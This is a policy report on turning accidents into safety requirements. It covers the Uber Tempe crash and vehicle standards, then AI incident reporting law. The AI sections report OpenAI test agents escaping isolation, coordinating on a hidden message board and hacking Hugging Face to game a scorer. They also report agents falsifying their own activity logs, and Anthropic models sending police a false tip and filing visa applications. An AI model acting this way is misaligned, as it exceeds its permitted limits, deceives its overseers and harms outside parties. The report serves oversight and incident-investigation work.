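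The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system switched on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked. Uber and Volvo solved both compatibility problems within nine months of the crash, so they could probably have solved them beforehand.

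### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. It listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

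Like Hutchinson at Armagh, the NTSB named one person's mistake first. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs their help, and this operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Uber had reason to expect the problem. In the eleven months to February 2018, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it seldom checked the video from the cameras facing them. In autumn 2017 it had cut each car's crew from two people to one, which let it test more cars. It had no safety department or formal safety plan.

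Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing a week later. By the time Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it had removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's past positions when reclassifying it. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

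### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations in November 2019. None of them tells a company how its software should classify objects or when it should brake. The NTSB acknowledged that it would be difficult to develop a standard measure of how well a system perceives the road, so it asked for process requirements instead. Two later NTSB pages, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* and *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, give their status:

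| Addressed to | Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require companies testing automated cars to submit a safety self-assessment | Open in April 2026, response unacceptable |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the self-assessments and check that the safeguards are adequate | Open in April 2026, response unacceptable |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators | Open in April 2026, awaiting response |
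| Arizona | Have experts review applications before granting a permit | Open in April 2026, awaiting response |
| The association of state motor vehicle administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same two measures | Closed December 2020 |
| Uber | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed April 2024 |

The NTSB can close a recommendation without being satisfied with the result, so the last two rows do not prove that anyone did what it asked. The NTSB closed the last recommendation after another developer had bought Uber's self-driving unit.

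NHTSA (2020) rejected the first two recommendations in a letter of 6 March 2020. It wrote that developers had not agreed on how to judge the safety of the information in a self-assessment, and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to make progress. The lack of agreement is a reasonable objection to setting a pass mark, especially for an agency that has to write its standards in objective terms, but a weaker objection to requiring companies to submit a report. Only 16 companies had submitted one voluntarily by the time of the NTSB's investigation, while 62 had permits to test in California.

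### Harm without a fault

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash, but ISO 26262, the main standard for electronics in cars, deals with malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software bug that makes the brakes behave in a way the designers did not intend. Engineers following it rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it, and these ratings determine how rigorous the design and testing must be. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the rating for driver control is a problem for a car with no driver.

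ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as its designers intended. The cause may be a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range, or a gap in the specification. Uber's system had such a gap because it could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. Under the standard, engineers search for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and keep reducing the number of unknown ones until the remaining risk is reasonable. This approach still depends on finding enough of those conditions before the car goes on sale.

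UL 4600 applies to the vehicle as a whole. It calls for the developer to produce a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The first edition was 281 pages long and consisted mostly of prompts about things a developer might forget, such as lightning strikes and black tyre tread on fresh black asphalt. The standard also counts property damage as a loss and recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, whereas engineers using ISO 26262 usually consider each hazard separately.

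The drawback of this flexibility is that the people who write a safety case also define "safe" in it. Koopman and Widen acknowledge this, even though Koopman was the lead technical contributor to UL 4600. An independent assessor has to review the case, but the assessor may work for the same company. A developer that passes gets no certificate and does not have to tell anyone, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

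Of the three standards, UL 4600 has the clearest link to an accident. It grew out of a talk on self-driving cars at a UL event on 26 April 2018, five weeks after Herzberg's death. Uber's head of safety was among the first members of the panel that approved it, and Uber had published its own framework for a safety case in 2019. UL published the standard on 1 April 2020. The timing and Uber's involvement suggest that the Tempe crash influenced the standard, but UL might have written it anyway. The standard also fits the accident imperfectly. The NTSB expected it to focus on finished vehicles that need no human supervision, and not to give comprehensive guidance on testing unfinished ones with an operator on board.

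ISO 26262 came from other industries. *Functional Safety for Road Vehicles* (Ross, 2016) traces it to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety electronics, which German carmakers and suppliers began adapting in the early 2000s. ISO published the result in November 2011. Ross recalls that the chemical disasters at Seveso and Bhopal strongly influenced plant engineering when he entered the field, but he does not credit any car accident with the standard. *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262* (Yoshida, 2019) reported that the committee behind ISO 21448 wanted to cover driver assistance and self-driving systems that could fail even with sound hardware and bug-free software. ISO issued a preliminary version in January 2019 and the full standard in June 2022. Work on it had started before the Tempe crash, so the crash illustrates the need for the standard better than it explains its origin.

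A later specification, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts the two ISO standards to AI components in vehicles and guides engineers in arguing that those components are safe, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

### Crash reports

NHTSA refused to require self-assessments, but in June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes. Until then, it had received timely notice of only some crashes, and manufacturers varied in what they reported, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The order relied on NHTSA's existing power to look for defects, so the agency did not need a new safety standard.

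The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver keeps watch. Companies must report certain crashes if the system was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash. These include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. NHTSA amended the order in May 2023, mostly to formalise existing practice. A further amendment in June 2025 kept the basic duty to report but significantly eased some of the requirements, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

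NHTSA can use the reports to spot a dangerous pattern, such as repeated collisions with parked fire engines. They are much less useful for comparing companies. Several companies may report the same crash, sometimes with different details, so NHTSA warns that the totals in some of its charts exceed the number of crashes. The reports also omit the number of miles each system has driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

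Some crashes never reach the database because the manufacturer does not hear about them. The NTSB found that Ford had no way to learn about two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, that involved its Level 2 system and met the reporting criteria. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send it crash data will tend to report more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them, even if its cars are safer. GAO noticed the same weakness in medical device reporting in 1986. In 2026 the NTSB recommended that new cars with Level 2 systems automatically notify the manufacturer of a crash.

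The order also misses problems that do not end in a crash. San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents of robotaxis (driverless taxis) interfering with its work, for example by stopping in front of emergency vehicles. Koopman and Widen note that nobody could definitively link these incidents to an injury, but a stopped car can harm a patient by delaying an ambulance.

In 2025 NHTSA planned to make the order a permanent rule before it expired in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. In a 2026 notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA seeks renewed approval to collect the reports for three years.

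### The Cruise collision

In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her before stopping. It then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. Pulling over is usually the safe thing to do after a collision. Cruise treated the event as a freak accident, but Koopman and Widen argue that after hitting someone, a car should never start moving again until it has established where that person is.

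Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA but left out the dragging, and California's motor vehicle department said the company had not properly disclosed the dragging to it either. The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month. In 2024 Cruise paid a civil penalty to NHTSA for its incomplete reports and a criminal fine for submitting a false one.

California could act within weeks because Cruise needed its permission to operate. The state only had to withdraw a permit, without writing a rule or proving that the software was defective. The crash-reporting order gave federal authorities grounds to punish the omission. Neither the permit requirement nor the order would have worked as well without the robotaxi's own video of what happened. A regulator that depends on a company's recordings needs the power to demand all of them.

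### Recall by software update

Cruise also recalled its robotaxis and changed their software so that they would stay put after a similar collision. A company can send such an update over the air to every car it operates, and owners of private cars can often receive updates this way too. Such updates largely solve the old problem of recalled vehicles that never get repaired.

The new software may not fix the problem. Tesla's driving software once allowed cars to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. Tesla had programmed this behaviour deliberately, so it was easy to remove in a recall. Another Tesla recall followed at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which had injured 15 people and killed one. Koopman and Widen write that this recall addressed a pattern of losses, not a specific defect that engineers could reproduce. Drivers were using the system where it was not meant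 to work and were not paying enough attention. Tesla's update added warnings and checks on the driver, but crashes continued, and in 2024 NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy was adequate.

NHTSA can therefore use recalls against AI failures that nobody fully understands, much as it does with mechanical ones. But it does not approve a remedy before the manufacturer releases it, and an update that corrects one behaviour may change others.

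### What binds in late 2026

| Rule | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 | Nobody, unless a contract, permit or law requires them |
| US vehicle safety standards | Makers of new vehicles sold in the United States, but no standard tests automated driving as a whole |
| US recall law | Makers of vehicles and equipment in the United States |
| US crash-reporting order | The manufacturers and operators NHTSA names |
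| California's permit rules | Companies testing or operating automated cars on the state's public roads |
| UN Regulation on automated driving | Once in force, manufacturers seeking approval under it in countries that apply it |
| UN global technical regulation | Nobody, until a country adopts it in its own law |

Voluntary standards can still spread widely. Automotive IQ's *Car safety* reports that carmakers adopted ISO 26262 quickly although no government had required it. Carmakers buy parts from many suppliers and can use contracts to make those suppliers follow the standard. A company that builds its own driving system has no carmaker as a customer to impose the standard on it.

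American policy has lately focused on removing obstacles to automated vehicles. In April 2025 the Department of Transportation announced a framework that eased crash-reporting requirements and opened an exemption programme for automated vehicles to cars built in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). NHTSA had also proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for reviewing automated vehicles, and carmakers were commenting on it that March. In April 2026, according to the NTSB, there were still no federal requirements for managing safety risks when companies test automated cars on public roads.

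On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers have to present a safety case and run a safety management system of the kind the NTSB had asked Uber to set up. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the forum also adopted a parallel global technical regulation that combines simulation, track tests and road tests with monitoring after the cars go into service.

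Neither text becomes binding immediately on adoption. Countries in the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement, which include Japan and most of Europe, have six months from formal notice to object to a new UN Regulation, so this one could not take effect before late December 2026. Countries that apply it must then accept vehicles that the others approve under it. The United States is not part of that agreement but belongs to the 1998 agreement behind the global technical regulation, under which a country that votes for a text must consider adopting it but may decide not to.

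## How AI incidents are reported and investigated

The NTSB could reconstruct Elaine Herzberg's death second by second because a fatal crash is hard to hide and NTSB investigators have a legal right to examine the car. An accident with a general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a chatbot, may leave only logs that belong to the developer. Until recently, few developers had to tell anyone what those logs contained, and most of the public record of AI accidents came from volunteers and newspapers.

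### Databases built from news reports

The AI Incident Database covers both harm and near harm. Anyone can submit a case, and its editors decide what to publish. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run a monitor since 2023 that searches online news for AI incidents and classifies them. It defines an incident as an event that led to harm (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026), so a near miss could appear in the database but not in the OECD's monitor.

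Both collections depend heavily on journalists, who mostly hear about failures that are odd, visible or linked to a particular victim. A journalist is unlikely to notice a program that turns down slightly too many loan applicants, or a model that misbehaves on a company's test computers. Companies miss failures too. In a study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A rise in the number of database entries may reflect more accidents, or just more journalists writing about AI.

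The entries also rarely contain enough detail for engineers to find a cause. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compared reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, drugs, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight had reporting systems besides independent databases. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary schemes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

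By one estimate, 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the aviation agency, but only 1 percent of the device problems that hospitals had in 1984 were reported to the FDA. A bird strike is easier to recognise than a faulty monitor, but the aviation agency also hears from more people. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the collision reports and added details to another 7 percent.

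### What developers have to report

In July 2025, Wei and Heim found only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, that had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI. China's rule concerned illegal content. Since then, California and New York have passed laws of their own. These are the main European and American duties:

| Duty | What a developer must report | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
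|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, on high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Not in practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, on the largest general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Yes, since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 2026 |
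| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | 72 hours | No, from January 2027 |

High-risk systems include software that helps choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 will have little effect before then. Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and other developers have signed does. For example, it allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

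A "serious incident" in the EU is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

California's definition is narrower in most respects. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), covers the most powerful models and lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

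1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
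4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce that behaviour.

Only the fourth kind can include near misses. An earlier version of New York's Act applied only to incidents on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, but legislators replaced that definition with California's.

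### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack software. The models worked as agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet, but they got around both restrictions. About 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The attacking agents obtained credentials and some private data.

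The dates come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 5–8 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team repairs the affected system, and the tests resume |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
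| 19–20 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, and the company connects its own models to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
| Late July | Hugging Face publishes a 23-page report |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

The victim discovered the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May, but the people who led the response to the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

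OpenAI's first account (OpenAI, 2026) said that the company's security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention what staff had seen in May. AI executives soon asked for more details, as Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Its August report included the May observations and said that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

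### Reportable in Europe but not in California

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's reports, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That left only the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer.

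The outside investigators later found some deception. Agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. The exception for tests may not apply, because OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. But the falsifications were small experiments, so it would be hard to show that they materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Snow also spoke more than two weeks before the investigators published this evidence. He was probably right about the law, which suggests that the law is too narrow.

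The emergency office defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law is not meant to collect reports of every security breach at AI companies. That limit is sensible for ordinary break-ins, but this attack came from a developer's own models, which had escaped its control. OpenAI itself has since called for the law to be strengthened.

The EU's definition covers more kinds of harm, and can include serious damage to property or a breach of rights even if nobody is hurt. The code of practice also specifically mentions cyberattacks. In this attack, agents gained extensive access to another company's computers and some of its private data. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, judged the incident reportable, and OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office.

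Herbosch warns that future incidents may not be reportable. If agents had escaped onto the internet without doing damage, the event would probably have been a near miss, which the EU's definition does not cover. The event OpenAI's staff saw in May may have been a near miss of this kind.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, although no law required it to. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the terms they agreed to.

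The investigators first had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided a larger one, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' board, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

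OpenAI first suggested in July that the models were after the test's answers. According to METR, however, the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers, but they thought the scoring program would also check how they had found them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could get past that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it.

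OpenAI's own investigation found another cause in the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198, some of which may have been impossible, made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also said that a program it uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had turned it on for these tests. That estimate is for the program as it worked in August, after OpenAI had studied the incident, so the July version might have done worse.

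The investigators could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They also had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves. They could not read all the transcripts, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in these agents' work and could not rule out that the agents had lied.

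OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. But METR also worried that a critical report might deter developers from inviting investigators in future, and acknowledged that this concern affected some judgement calls during drafting. An official investigator with a right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, because it would not need an invitation.

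### What the investigators agreed not to ask

The agreement covered seven questions about which models were involved, what they did and why. It left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company had investigated and repaired it properly. It also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. At Armagh, by contrast, Hutchinson examined the railway company's brakes and the conduct of its staff.

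The public had little independent evidence about what OpenAI's managers knew between May and July. Nathan Calvin of the think tank Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly discussed the company's organisational failures. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, with little success. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and on 16 November the state sued OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, but it may take years and end in a confidential settlement.

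### Anthropic finds its own incidents late

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also had trouble noticing what its models had done. On 18 July 2026, a model in an automated test sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, writing as though it were a person who might know something about the case. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later. The police filter had marked the tip as spam, so no detective pursued it, but the department called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

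Anthropic learned of the tip after 72 days and told the police nine days later, on day 81. Reporting deadlines generally run from the day the developer learns of an incident, so even a 15-day deadline would not have made a difference. Better monitoring might have shortened the delay by alerting Anthropic to the tip sooner.

Other cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) involved government websites. A model was supposed to complete a practice form, but the form failed to load. The model found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic notified it on 8 October, five months after the first submission. The company described the impact of all these cases as minimal, and turned off internet access during internal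 tests until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

An earlier, more serious case took even longer to find. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR before an outside investigation began, it discovered that its search had missed some, which contained a fourth incident, dating from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

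In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or at Irregular, a company involved in the tests, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter had not answered that question. The office also asked whether anyone had collected and reviewed the network logs.

Anthropic disclosed these incidents although no law clearly required it to. A company that searched fewer transcripts would have found fewer incidents and might have looked safer. This makes companies hard to compare by their incident counts, a problem regulators also have with carmakers' crash reports.

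### The White House asks for reports

In response to Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, said on 9 October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). It called this a national security obligation and not a voluntary step, but did not mention penalties or means of enforcement in its statement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

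The task force told developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But a demand with no penalty is closer to the power industry's rules before 2005 than to a binding standard. The government could put pressure on a developer in other ways, for example through its contracts.

A developer also needs to know what to report, to whom and in what form. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for this. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) thinks these steps may matter more than the visa applications that led to them.

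Several bodies have designed forms for reporting AI incidents. The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria, which countries can adapt to their own laws. The European standards organisation ETSI has worked on a format called the AI Common Incident Expression. Sidhu and colleagues propose another template, because they found no standard requirements for monitoring and reporting.

Even with a reporting form, people can count incidents differently. Twenty visa applications could be counted as one incident or twenty, and the attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents, raises the same problem. Unless everyone follows the same counting rule, regulators cannot tell from the totals whether a problem is getting worse.

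### Proposals and objections

In September 2026, the think tank GovAI published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. It recommends that these laws require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to tell a regulator in May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The regulator could then have asked whether the tests should continue.

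But there could be very many near misses. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts, the first stage flagged 9.2 million for closer review, most of them presumably harmless. The FDA fell badly behind on malfunction reports in the 1990s, and an AI regulator could easily fall further behind. A law could reduce the number of reports by covering only cases in which a model got past a control. Developers would still argue about borderline cases, and Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between an incident and a near miss as an unsolved problem.

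GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. According to The Decoder, METR says that investigators need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, investigators got only part of this access. Locking away a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevents investigators from testing what the model would do in slightly different circumstances. A law could require the developer to keep a copy that investigators can run under strict isolation, though the attack happened because OpenAI's isolation had failed.

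Developers can also object that investigators would see trade secrets. To protect such secrets, OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. An official body could examine secret material without publishing it, as financial and nuclear regulators do. Finding enough qualified investigators may be harder than protecting secrets. Three experts needed hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of AI assistance to study about a week of activity, and they still could not check all of it.

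Investigators also need developers to keep the evidence. When OpenAI repaired its system in July, it wiped the agents' first message board before the people in charge knew what the board was. Some of the agents' transcripts survived, so OpenAI lost less evidence than the Yakima hospital did when it threw away its trays. GovAI recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. Since agents may try to alter their own records, developers would need to keep copies where the agents cannot reach them.

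Keeping records for a long time can endanger customers' privacy when the records include their conversations, and researchers have shown that removing names does not always hide who wrote them. The risk is much smaller for internal tests, where the "user" is usually another program. The Hugging Face attack and the cases Anthropic disclosed in October all arose in testing or internal use, so a retention rule limited to testing and internal use would have covered them.

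The hardest disagreement is over legal protection. A candid report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove the same things. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible. GovAI suggests trialling "safe harbour" arrangements, which would protect developers that report early and openly.

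People report more freely when the recipient cannot punish them, but that protection could let a careless developer escape the consequences by reporting first. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because the two aims often require opposite designs. They suggest that governments may need separate systems, such as a confidential one for industry staff and another through which the public can complain to a regulator.

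A narrower protection might work for AI, in which courts refuse to accept an incident report as evidence but still let plaintiffs obtain the underlying logs and emails. Congress gave hospitals similar protection for device reports in 1990, except where the person reporting knew the information was false. If the AI protection had the same exception, a developer that left out the worst part of an incident, as Cruise did, could still be punished.

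Finally, GovAI recommends that developers plan how to correct each failure and that someone check that they carry out the plan. AECL had planned corrections to the Therac-25 but had not installed them before the last overdose.

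## From AI incidents to technical requirements

A thorough incident report completes only the first two of the six steps between an accident and a working remedy. In 2026, governments tried several ways to take the remaining steps with AI. They acted fastest when they banned something or gave a company an order, because neither needed a technical standard. The technical standards they attempted were voluntary or late.

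### Ten practices for agents that break their limits

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents might act without permission during training or testing. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the practices on 16 October 2026, 97 days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

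The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the explicit or implicit limits on the task, or the measures that keep people in charge. Instructions from an attacker count as instructions, so an agent that obeys malicious text hidden on a web page has not caused a control incident. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

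Neither definition requires harm, unlike most definitions in California's law and the EU's. The attack on Hugging Face fell below California's threshold but is clearly a control incident. The episode OpenAI's staff saw in May, when agents reached the internet without permission, was probably one too. The agencies also mention unauthorised messages to outsiders, which would cover the false murder tip Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police.

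The definition depends heavily on the word "significant". An agent that cheats on a test has usually broken an implicit rule, and a large developer may see this happen thousands of times. The agencies tell developers to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring as future work. Until the agencies settle how to score severity, two companies with identical logs could count very different numbers of incidents.

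Most of the practices are written as instructions, so they already look like requirements. An inspector could check whether a developer has run drills, but not whether it has followed the advice to "abide by good engineering practices". NERC had to rewrite its old operating policies for the same reason. The agencies saved some work by tying many of the practices to NIST's existing cybersecurity framework.

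### Did the Hugging Face attack prompt them?

The timing suggests that it did. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, writes that the guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations. But the agencies do not make this connection in the main part of the document. When they write that "these incidents" raise new problems, they mean incidents that "might occur", not those of the summer. The NSA's press release (2026) names no incident either.

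NIST had also started work on the subject well before July. Under the federal AI Action Plan of July 2025, it was to help include AI in the standards and practices that incident response teams use. It held a workshop with more than 400 participants on 14 May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) attributes the resulting report to that directive.

The workshop slides are the best evidence of what changed. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) outlined two planned pieces of work, one on attacks against AI systems and one on misuse and malfunction. Its examples of malfunction were made-up answers, cheating on a task's goal, flattery that encourages delusions, and failures in places such as critical infrastructure. It did not mention agents breaking out of a test. Five months later, the agencies published a document almost entirely about agents that exceed their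 limits, including advice on stopping them from communicating in secret.

The agencies therefore probably chose their first topics because of the summer's escapes, but NIST would have written something about AI incidents anyway, because the work had already begun, as it had before the accidents at Armagh and Chatsworth.

One piece of the agencies' advice does closely match the summer's events. They caution developers against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. According to Johnson, METR's president had told Congress earlier in October that this had become normal practice in the industry because there is too much data for people to read.

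### How the practices could become binding

The practices are voluntary. The NSA "strongly" encourages organisations to adopt them and calls them particularly crucial for people protecting defence contractors' networks. If the Pentagon wrote them into its contracts, they would bind only developers that wanted the work.

Congress could also make some of these practices law. Two days before they appeared, Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wanted mandatory federal safety standards and independent testing. Cantwell is preparing to lead the Senate committee that would probably handle such a bill.

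### The ban on nudification apps

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs to undress women and, in some cases, children. Grok posted the pictures publicly in its replies, and governments in several countries began investigations. An app called DeepNude, which did the same thing to photographs of women, had already gone on sale in 2019.

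The EU already had a suitable law in progress when the scandal broke. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission had published a package of proposals to simplify the EU's digital rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One part amended the AI Act, mainly to delay some duties and make others easier to meet. Legislators added a ban on "nudification" during negotiations. In June 2026 the Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Members voted on the whole amendment, so the count does not show how many supported the ban.

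The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December. The rule took about seven months counting from Grok, or about seven years counting from DeepNude. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) mentions neither, referring only to the "widespread use" of such systems and an urgent need for a ban.

The ban moved quickly partly because the rest of the amendment had a deadline. Duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and legislators wanted to postpone them first, which they did six days before that date. Supporters of the American Railway Safety Act have been looking for a similar opportunity.

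### Why a ban can be quicker than a technical requirement

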